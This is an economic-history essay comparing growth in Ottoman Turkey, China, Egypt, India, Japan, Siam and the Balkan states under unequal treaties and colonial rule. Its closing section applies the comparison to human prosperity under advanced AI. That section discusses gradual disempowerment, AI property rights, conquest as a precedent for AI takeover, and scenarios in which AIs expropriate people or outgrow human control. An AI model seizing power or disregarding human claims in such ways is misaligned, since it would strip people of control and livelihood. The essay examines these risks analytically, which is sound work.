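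Some of this similarity may come from how historians made the estimates. Where Maddison had no figures for a country, he assumed that it had grown as fast as its neighbours, or even as fast as a neighbouring region. Pamuk chose his rates for the Middle East from indirect evidence on taxes and trade. Countries that diverged could therefore have similar rates in the table. The rates are also sensitive to small errors. If Turkey's true income in 1870 was 10 per cent higher than the estimate, its growth rate was 0.5 per cent rather than 0.7, a bigger difference than the spread among those five countries.

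In notes reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, the Maddison Project acknowledges that even large bureaucratic states such as China and the Ottoman Empire rarely collected the data needed to estimate income.

Comparing levels of income between countries is harder still, because it requires a common set of prices. Bolt and van Zanden tested the 1990 prices against independent historical comparisons between pairs of countries and found that these prices accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. The 2011 prices did worse, and made Iraq the richest country in the world in 1820. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, keep the 1990 prices for the newest release. Even with these prices, a gap of 10 or 15 per cent between two countries in the table may not reflect a real difference in income.

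GDP includes profits and interest paid abroad, so it could overstate how well people in the colonies fared, but the effect on growth rates is smaller than one might expect. If such payments had risen from zero to 5 per cent of Indonesian output between 1870 and 1910, residents' income would still have grown by about 1 per cent a year.

### Turkey and occupied Egypt

Egypt is probably the best comparison for Turkey. Both governments defaulted in the mid-1870s and then had to let Europeans supervise their finances. But Britain invaded Egypt in 1882, after Egyptian army officers challenged that supervision. British advisers directed the government from then on, although Egypt legally remained part of the Ottoman Empire until 1914.

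Pamuk estimates that output per head fell by 4 per cent in both countries during the 1870s. From that low point to 1913, his figures imply growth of about 1.1 per cent a year in each. On this evidence, occupation was neither better nor worse for average income than the Ottoman combination of capped tariffs and creditor control.

Egypt's growth rate is disputed. Tarik Yousef used monetary data to estimate that output per head rose by more than 80 per cent between 1886–87 and 1913, or about 2 per cent a year. Bent Hansen and Michael Wattleworth's figures for farm output and food consumption suggest a rise of 40 per cent. Pamuk prefers the lower estimate because the higher one implies that Egypt was extremely poor in the 1880s. To reach 1,050 dollars a head in 1913 at Yousef's rate, Egypt would have started from about 580 dollars, well below Pamuk's figure for 1870.

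Ordinary Egyptians may have gained less than the average suggests, because a small number of landowners held much of the land. An unskilled building worker's daily money wage in Cairo rose from £0.05 in the 1860s to £0.06 in the 1900s. The same wage rose less in Istanbul but much more in Damascus and Aleppo, which Britain did not occupy.

Under British control, Egypt lost some freedom that the Ottoman government kept. In 1901 Egypt's British-run administration put an 8 per cent tax on cloth from local cotton mills, which cancelled the protection that the 8 per cent import duty gave them. The Ottoman government could not raise its import duty alone, but nobody could make it tax its own mills.

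### India and China

India and China were both huge farming countries, and the Maddison Project has figures for both over eighty years. The table gives output per head in 1990 dollars. The Chinese figures differ a little from Ma and de Jong's.

| | 1850 | 1870 | 1900 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 595 | 535 | 600 | 730 |
| China | 540 | 595 | 610 | 635 |

India's output per head was 10 per cent higher than China's in 1850, about 10 per cent lower in 1870, level with it in 1900 and 14 per cent higher in 1930. Between 1850 and 1930 it rose by 22 per cent, while China's rose by 18 per cent. These figures are too rough to support a safe conclusion about whether direct British rule was better for growth, and the result depends on the years compared. India grew much faster than China between 1870 and 1930 but more slowly between 1850 and 1900.

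India had far more modern industry and transport than China. In 1894 it had about 30,000 kilometres of railway, compared with China's 364, and in 1913 it had more than six million cotton spindles, compared with China's 800,000. This large difference did so little for average income that railways and mills are a poor guide to how either country fared. Most people in both countries farmed, and their harvests per head changed slowly.

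The colonial government could also borrow more cheaply. Niall Ferguson and Moritz Schularick found in 2006 that British colonies paid lower interest in London than independent countries with similar economies, because investors trusted British control. But Indian taxpayers had to send about £17 million a year to Britain around 1900 for debt interest, pensions, the army and other costs. This was very roughly 2 per cent of India's national income, a larger share than China paid on its indemnity and earlier foreign loans. Some of the money paid for railways that India used, while China received nothing in return for its indemnities.

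A colony could have more freedom in economic policy than a formally sovereign state. India had less control of its tariff than China in the 1890s but more in the 1920s. In 1896, under pressure from Lancashire, the colonial government set a duty of 3.5 per cent on imported cotton cloth and taxed Indian mill cloth at the same rate. After the First World War, Britain gave much more freedom over tariffs to the Indian government, which began to protect steel in 1924, five years before China's new tariff took effect.

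The largest difference between India and China was in deaths from war, which output per head does not measure. India had a major revolt in 1857 but nothing comparable to the Taiping Rebellion. British rule did not prevent famine, and many millions of Indians died in the famines of 1876–78, 1896–97 and 1899–1900, despite the railways. India then had no famine on that scale until 1943, whereas several million people starved in north-western China at the end of the 1920s.

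### Japan under the treaties

Japan signed its main commercial treaties in 1858, under threat from Western navies. The treaties first set the duty on most imports at 20 per cent, but in 1866, after foreign warships bombarded Shimonoseki, Japan had to cut it to about 5 per cent.

Japan industrialized despite caps on its tariffs, whereas Siam and Iran had similar caps and built hardly any factories. Since the results differed so much under similar restrictions, tariff caps cannot be the main explanation for any of them.

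In 1910 Japan's output per head was only about 20 per cent above Turkey's. The gap widened later, as Japan's growth rose from 1 per cent a year between 1870 and 1910 to 1.8 per cent between 1910 and 1930. Tariff autonomy may have helped after 1911, but the First World War also removed European competitors from Asian markets.

Japan faced lighter burdens than China, so its success does not show that China's could be overcome. Japan's treaties banned the opium trade and kept foreign merchants in the ports until 1899, while in China foreigners could send goods inland at a favourable tax rate. Japanese officials ran the customs. The government took two fairly small loans in London, in 1870 and 1873, and then no more until 1897, so foreign creditors never controlled its taxes. Japan's record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the effects of capped tariffs but very little about those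 of indemnities or opium.

Japan was also richer than China to begin with. Bolt and van Zanden's figures put its output per head two-thirds higher in 1850, before the treaties. Japanese labourers may not have shared in this lead, since Allen and colleagues estimate that eighteenth-century building workers across Asia had real incomes at about the level of the poorer parts of Europe. Still, average income had been rising slowly in Japan but not in China.

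Siam is a better test of the treaties' own effects because it had no civil war like China's and paid no indemnity on the same scale. Its 1855 treaty with Britain limited import duties to 3 per cent. If Maddison's weak figures are right, output per head rose by more than a third between 1870 and 1913 as farmers cleared land to grow rice for export. This looks much like the Ottoman record of moderate growth from farming, with little modern industry.

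### The Balkan states

Greece, Serbia and Bulgaria left the Ottoman Empire but did not escape foreign control, so they are an imperfect guide to what Turkey lost by staying under the sultan. The Treaty of Berlin (1878) kept the Ottoman commercial treaties and consular courts in force in Bulgaria. Greece defaulted in 1893 and in 1898 had to accept an international commission's control over part of its revenue. Serbia and Bulgaria also pledged taxes to foreign lenders under some form of supervision.

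Economic historians have reached opposite conclusions about growth in these countries. David Good and Tongshu Ma estimated that output per head rose by more than 1 per cent a year between 1870 and 1910 throughout central and eastern Europe, almost fast enough to keep up with western Europe. They had no output figures for much of the region, so they estimated GDP from a few things that governments did record, using a formula fitted to countries with known GDP. The results are reliable only if the same relationship held in Bulgaria and Serbia.

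Michael Palairet, a historian of the Balkan economies, argued that income per head in Bulgaria and Serbia fell after independence. Small farmers took over land from larger estates, sold less of what they grew and bought less from the towns.

Pamuk takes a position between the two, based on newer national accounts. These show that Greek output per head grew by just under 1 per cent a year after 1870, while Bulgarian output per head hardly grew in the two decades before the war. Western Europe's grew by 1.3 per cent a year, so the Balkan states fell further behind it, as Turkey did.

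Pamuk's comparison of incomes just before the war is even less favourable to independence. At current exchange rates, income per head was about £10.6 in Bulgaria, £10 in Turkey and £8 in Serbia. It was £12 in Lebanon and higher still in the Istanbul region and the remaining Ottoman provinces in Europe. The rich ports of Istanbul and Salonica must have raised that last average, but the figures do not show that people still under Ottoman rule were poorer than people in the states that had become independent.

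Money wages for unskilled building workers rose far more in the new states than in Istanbul. Between the 1860s and the 1900s, they rose by half in Greece and by 60 per cent in Bulgaria.

The farmers Palairet studied may also have been better off than their output suggests. A family that no longer gave a landlord part of its harvest could eat more, even if it grew less and sold hardly anything. But some of the gains came at the expense of Muslims, hundreds of thousands of whom fled Bulgaria during and after the war of 1877–78. Their neighbours took over much of their land. Bulgaria's income per head leaves out the refugees' losses because they had left the country.

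### Why some countries escaped conquest

Whether foreign powers conquered a country depended partly on its location, size, military strength and trade. Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and Iran between Russia and British India, so rival empires had reasons to leave both as buffers. China was too large to conquer easily. Britain supported the Ottoman Empire for decades largely to keep Russia away from the Mediterranean. Japan was distant, had many trained soldiers and offered less trade than China.

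These differences could affect growth directly and make the comparison misleading. Suppose ten countries have strong governments and grow by 1 per cent a year, while ten have weak governments and grow by 0.3 per cent, whoever rules them. If foreigners conquer eight of the weak countries and two of the strong ones, the colonies will average 0.44 per cent and the independent countries 0.86 per cent. Independence will seem to nearly double the growth rate, although it has no effect.

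The error can also make colonial rule look better than it was. Empires wanted places that could pay for their own occupation, such as Bengal and Java, and often left poor mountain country alone. Colonies might therefore do well because they had good soil and harbours.

In 1994 the economist M. Shahid Alam found that sovereign countries grew faster than colonies in the first half of the twentieth century. That fits the view that self-government helps growth, but the same pattern would appear if stronger states had been more likely to stay sovereign. Most statistical studies of colonial rule have struggled to separate these two explanations.

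The best-known study, by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson in 2001, compares 64 former colonies with one another rather than with independent countries. It uses the death rates of early European settlers, soldiers and clergy to predict where Europeans settled and built institutions that protected property. The colonies where they did so are richer today. David Albouy later pointed out that 36 of the 64 had been assigned death rates from other countries, often on weak grounds. Even if the result holds, it shows that some kinds of colonial rule did more for later income than others, and has no bearing on whether Turkey would have gained or lost by becoming a colony.

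James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote (2009) studied 81 islands and used wind patterns to predict how early sailing ships would have reached each one. They found that islands with an extra century of colonial rule have about 40 per cent higher income today. Wind is a useful predictor because it has little to do with how well an island was governed before Europeans came. But on many islands disease, violence and migration had replaced much of the original population, so those who now have higher incomes are often not descended from the people who were conquered.

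Lakshmi Iyer's 2010 study of India is closer to the present question because Britain governed some districts directly and left others to Indian princes under British supervision, an arrangement somewhat like semi-colonial subordination. Districts under direct rule later had more productive farms, but Britain had tended to annex the better land. To correct for this, Iyer used a policy of 1848–56 under which Britain took over states whose rulers died without a natural heir, which was largely a matter of chance. After this correction, the advantage in farming disappeared, and the directly ruled districts had fewer schools, health centres and roads in the decades after independence.

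This is the strongest evidence that people could do better under their own rulers than under direct foreign rule, even when foreigners limited what those rulers could do. But it concerns public services long afterwards, and the princes did not have to pay for lost wars or negotiate with a dozen treaty powers.

No comparable test exists for the Ottoman Empire or China. Only a handful of large states were ever in their position, and they differed in almost everything else, so adding more colonies to the data would not solve the problem.

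### Was the foreign presence too small to matter?

Because statistics provide so little evidence, historians have argued about mechanisms. In 1972 the *Bulletin of Concerned Asian Scholars* published two opposing articles about China. Andrew Nathan, an American political scientist, argued that foreign trade and investment were too small relative to China's economy to have determined its development, and that their effects were mixed. Investment estimates are consistent with his point about size. The economist C. F. Remer put foreign investment in China in 1914 at about 1.6 billion American dollars, or less than 4 dollars a head.

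Joseph Esherick replied that such averages hid the damage. He argued that foreigners concentrated on the modern parts of the economy, where growth should have begun, and on the government, which should have promoted it. Indemnities took money that China could have invested, and foreign powers helped keep weak, conservative governments in office.

Later evidence partly supports each side. Chinese firms made most of the country's factory goods by 1933, so foreigners had not shut them out of modern industry. But Esherick was right that averages mislead on public finance, because payments that were small relative to national income took about two-fifths of the central government's revenue.

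Nathan's argument that foreign business was too small to hold China back also implies that it was probably too small to have driven China's development. Defenders of the treaty ports tend to overlook this implication.

### Moulder on Japan and China

In *Japan, China and the Modern World Economy* (1977), the sociologist Frances Moulder argued that Japan industrialized and China did not because the West treated them differently. Most earlier writers had pointed to differences between the two societies, such as Japan's feudal past or China's Confucian officials, but Moulder thought the countries had been broadly similar before the treaties. China had tea and silk to sell and a vast market for opium, so Western powers pressed it harder and drew it further into a world economy that they dominated. Japan had less to offer, and its government had time to build a centralized state that could support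 industry.

The wars fit her account. China lost wars to Britain, France and Japan and then faced an eight-country invasion, while Japan suffered a few bombardments and paid an indemnity of $3 million. Her account explains trade less well. By the early twentieth century Japan traded far more per head than China and depended more on foreign markets, so heavy involvement in the world economy cannot by itself have prevented industrialization. Coercion and debt are more plausible causes than trade.

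Her claim that the two countries started out alike has also become harder to defend. Their incomes differed, and Tuan-Hwee Sng and Chiaki Moriguchi found in 2014 that Japanese governments before 1850 taxed more per head than the Qing and provided more local public goods. They attribute the difference partly to size. An emperor in Beijing could not watch distant officials closely, so he kept taxes low to limit how much they could extort. Japan's rulers governed smaller territories and could supervise their officials more easily. The Meiji government that took power in 1868 inherited a population used to paying substantial taxes.

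### Rebellion, taxation and institutions

Loren Brandt, Debin Ma and Thomas Rawski attribute China's slow growth mainly to domestic causes. In a 2014 article, they argue that new technology and wider trade took more than half a century to produce much growth because the Qing system rewarded officials and local elites for protecting existing arrangements. Formal taxes were low, but officials lived on informal payments, and investors could not rely on them to respect a new business that threatened someone powerful. Change came only when defeat by Japan in 1895 made the old system impossible to defend.

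The Qing state was small. Ma and de Jong estimate that recorded public spending, including by the provinces, averaged only 1.7 per cent of output between 1840 and 1912. The true figure must be higher, since local officials collected and spent much that they did not report. The central treasury's share of recorded spending had fallen from about 30 per cent in the early Qing period to 13 per cent before 1894. Such a government could hardly have built railways or schools on Japan's scale, even with no indemnity to pay.

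Rebellion did more immediate damage. Ma and de Jong estimate that the wars of the 1850s and 1860s hurt industry and services more than farming, and that total output did not return to its earlier level until the start of the 1890s. Japan began to industrialize during the roughly forty years China took to recover.

The timing of China's recovery also supports the domestic explanation. Output per head began to grow around 1900, after the government had started to reform but while foreign control was near its peak. If the treaties had been the main obstacle, growth should have come when they were loosened.

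Foreign pressure and domestic weakness are hard to separate as explanations. China's reforms followed a defeat by a foreign power, and the indemnities from that war and the Boxer uprising left little money to carry them out. Trade could also expose the economy to problems abroad. Ma and de Jong link the fall in output in the late 1890s to war, bad weather and weaker exports, with tea sales declining after the 1880s and sales of silk goods declining in the 1890s.

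The Ottoman record helps test the argument about taxation. By 1880 the Ottoman government collected about a tenth of national output, several times the share recorded for public spending in China, and it had been reforming its laws and administration for forty years. Turkey grew while China stagnated, which suggests a more capable state helped. But Turkey grew no faster than Siam or occupied Egypt, and the Ottoman government spent much of its larger revenue on armies and debts.

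## What can this history say about human prosperity under advanced AI?

Turkish output per head rose by about three-quarters between 1820 and 1913, although for most of that time the Ottoman government could not raise its own import duties. Some writers hope that if artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions, people could also live better despite having much less say than they do now.

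The hope that people could prosper under advanced AI without controlling it is reasonable up to a point, because control and comfort are different things. Bales distinguishes "power over" from "power to" in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, and asks under what conditions AI gaining power would mean humanity losing it. A fig grower near Izmir in 1913 probably had more power to feed and clothe his family than his grandfather had, while his government had little power over the foreign merchants who bought his crop.

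### Living on property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi imagines a future in which human labour is worth nothing and people live off income from their land, shares and bonds. To protect that property, he would let AIs earn wages and own property too, so that they would also lose out if property became insecure. He points out that 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion. He thinks they don't mainly because every other owner would then fear being the next target, and would stop working and investing.

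In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein make a related proposal to give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. They argue that under present law humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other even though both would gain from peace. These rights would let the two sides build up a habit of small, profitable trades. Assadi notes that this plan, unlike his own, assumes AIs will still want to buy human labour.

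*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique published on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a simpler reason for hope. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to the humans who own capital, and if AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. However, it predicts that power will become concentrated among a few humans, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. It also argues that handing decisions to AI that truly shared human aims could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

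### Institutions that no longer need people

The best-known opposing argument, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice help too, but they also depend on people having money and being hard to ignore. If machines can fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions could drift away from human interests without any AI planning to seize power.

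"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities even though the world is nominally very rich. The paper's main historical evidence is the rentier state, whose government is funded by oil or similar income and can therefore listen less to its citizens.

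Economists who model full automation tend to agree that labour's share of income would collapse, but pay need not fall with it. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same work. If the world had just enough computing power to do all the work humans do, labour and computing would each earn half of total income. If computing power then grew a hundredfold while wages still bought as much as before, labour's share would fall to about 1 per cent.

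Wages could also rise for some time before that. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that more automation would currently raise average wages, but would also lower labour's share of income and increase inequality. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI always raises output per worker, but it raises wages only if it complements labour. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a path on which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years of AI are therefore weak evidence about wages in later years.

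### Conquest as a precedent

Writers on AI have more often looked to conquest than to unequal treaties. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the speed of Spanish and Portuguese conquests to suggest how AI might take power, but warned that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. E-International Relations' *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes a similar comparison by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors. People in China have drawn a different lesson from the Opium War. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* links Chinese enthusiasm for AI to memories of poverty and humiliation and to the belief that nobody can resist technological progress, a reading in which the danger is being the country without the technology.

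Assadi answers arguments like Kokotajlo's with cases in which conquerors left people much of their property. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Assadi sees Tasmania, where British settlers destroyed a small and isolated population, as the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the conquerors. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and the lack of any shared legal system.

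His own examples suggest another explanation, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better. The Mongols and the British in India wanted taxes, so they needed people to keep working. The settlers in Tasmania wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants. Settlers also wanted the Cherokee's land, and Andrew Jackson's government removed the Cherokee even though they had adopted modern farming and signed treaties with the United States. Assadi replies that the removal was irrational because it made other tribes distrust American promises and prolonged costly wars, which may be true but did not protect the Cherokee.

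### Cheaper goods and dearer necessities

None of these arguments relies on the Ottoman or Chinese treaties. The treaty parallels that follow are inferences from the historical evidence in earlier sections, and the writers on AI have not endorsed them.

Cheap imports were the clearest benefit ordinary people received under the treaties, and AI could make a far wider range of goods and services cheap. But labourers in Istanbul could buy less in the 1860s than in the 1830s because food cost more, even though cloth had become much cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar danger, that AI could make software, entertainment and advice almost free while competing with people for land, energy and raw materials.

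In that case, who gains depends on what people buy. In the invented example below, the prices of food, housing and energy double, while all other prices fall by 90 per cent.

| | Cost of necessities | Cost of everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable household, before | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Comfortable household, after | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Poor household, before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Poor household, after | 160 | 2 | 162 |

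The comfortable household can buy the same things for 14 per cent less, while the poor one needs 62 per cent more income to live as it did before. The outcome could easily be better, since AI might also find cheaper ways to grow food, build houses and generate power. Ottoman farmers could not increase the supply of wheat nearly as fast as English mills increased the supply of cloth.

### Learning from the machines

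Chinese mill owners could profit from what they learned from foreigners partly because Chinese wages were low and foreign companies could not bring in millions of their own workers. The owner of an AI system that has learned a job does not face that limit, because they can copy the system by paying for more computing power. People might therefore learn a great deal from AI, and get better medicine because of it, without being able to earn a living from what they learned.

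Poor countries have the most to lose from advanced AI. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove the main source of catch-up growth for developing countries. Low wages helped Chinese and Japanese mills compete with richer rivals, but they would be no advantage if machines could do the work for less. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop investing in skills well before machines can replace them, because they expect the skills to lose value.

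Many workers who lost their trade under the treaties found other work, such as export farming or weaving with factory yarn, though some could not. This record is encouraging if automation leaves people plenty of other work, but much less so if it does not.

According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that machines may never take over many of today's jobs, because the jobs do not matter enough to economic growth to be worth the computing power. People could then keep their work, but their pay would stop rising with the economy.

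### A government that can do without its taxpayers

Foreign claims on revenue hurt China because its government collected so little tax. AI could create the opposite problem, in which a government collects more money than ever but hardly any of it from its citizens' work.

The Ottoman Public Debt Administration helped Bursa's silk growers, who had no control over it, because it wanted more tax from their silk. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of dependence on workers, and under full automation a government would no longer need workers for its revenue.

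*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is surely right that a government could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes people depend on the government for everything while the government depends less on them. The objection is serious, though democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work. Pensioners can vote, and most have working relatives who expect to retire one day. Nobody knows how secure pensioners would be if no one worked.

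### Getting control back

The duties in the Ottoman treaties of 1838–41 had little immediate effect, but the treaties took away the empire's option to protect its industry later. With AI too, a transfer of control can look harmless for years if people measure only its immediate effects.

Turkey and China eventually regained control, partly by defying the foreign powers while those powers were at war with one another and by boycotting foreign goods. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out this kind of reaction. He argues it considers only feedback that makes matters worse and depicts a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a slow loss of control would give people time to understand the problem and respond.

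The treaty record partly supports both criticisms, but recovery took about ninety years in each country. It also relied on pressure that may not work against AI, such as boycotts, which hurt sellers who need customers, and strikes, which hurt employers who need workers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protest, and automated police would not sympathize with protesters.

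### Rivals, distance and design

Competition among the foreign powers gave weaker states such as Siam some freedom of action. Competition among many AIs, or among the companies and governments that run them, might protect people in a similar way. But rivals can also share the concessions they win, as the treaty powers did in China through their most-favoured-nation clauses.

Assadi relies on a form of this protection, since he expects weaker AIs to defend property because stronger ones might take theirs. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), objected that AIs could agree to exclude those who do no useful work. Assadi answered that any AI might one day become obsolete and so would not want that rule. Filan also worried that one theft could set off others, and supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing first. With 100 independent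 AIs, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39 per cent. Assadi thinks the others might stop it, as the United States should have stopped settlers from taking Cherokee land.

Distance and public opinion also restrained the imperial powers. Britain had to send its soldiers halfway round the world to fight China, and it agreed to reduce its opium exports after a long campaign by opponents at home. Distance would not limit AI in the same way, because AI can run wherever there are computers. The values its developers train into it are the closest equivalent to public opinion at home.

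The strongest reason to expect a better outcome than under the treaties is that people build AI systems and can try to make them care about human welfare, whereas Ottoman ministers had no part in shaping the aims of British merchants. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because AIs that faithfully serve companies and governments will promote those institutions' interests even when they conflict with the public's.

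The Chinese Maritime Customs Service offers some support for each view. Delegating to foreign managers brought the Qing court more revenue for decades, but it also left a foreign official able to take control of the revenue after the 1911 revolution.

AI could also create far more wealth than steamships and cotton mills did. If world output grew a hundredfold and people received only 2 per cent of it, they would still have twice as much in total as they have today. People could therefore be very well off with a tiny share of output, provided that others respected their claim to that share and that most of it did not go to a few people. China's compradors grew rich from a foreign presence that did little to raise most Chinese people's incomes. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality under AI, partly because many AI companies are open only to large private investors. The economist Brian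 Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that such forecasts treat several separate questions as one, including how easily machines replace workers and who really pays a tax on capital.

### Why two cases cannot give a probability

We can learn little about people's chance of prospering under AI by counting the Ottoman Empire as a success and China as a failure. The count suggests an even chance, but a standard statistical calculation shows that this estimate is very uncertain. The calculation starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, then adjusts for the two results.

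| What counts as success by 1913 | Turkey | China | Estimated chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher output per head than in the earliest estimate | Yes | No | 50% | 9–91% |
| Kept pace with western Europe | No | No | 25% | 1–71% |
| Still had a state of its own | Yes | Yes | 75% | 29–99% |

The answer depends mostly on what counts as success, and the ranges are very wide even after that is settled. They should be wider still, because the calculation treats the Ottoman Empire and China as independent cases, although both dealt with many of the same powers and faced the same world markets. Both are also in the sample only because nobody had fully conquered them, and adding Tasmania or Siam would change the result.

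Adding more cases would not solve the main problem, which is that the stronger side in almost all the cases historians could add was human and needed other people as workers, taxpayers or customers. The few exceptions, such as Tasmania, are discouraging, but the settlers there had neither AI's potential to create wealth nor makers who could choose their values.

Forecasts about AI therefore depend far more on judgements about the technology than on history. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of that risk comes from the possibility that a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world economy and no longer need it, a position no treaty power was ever in.
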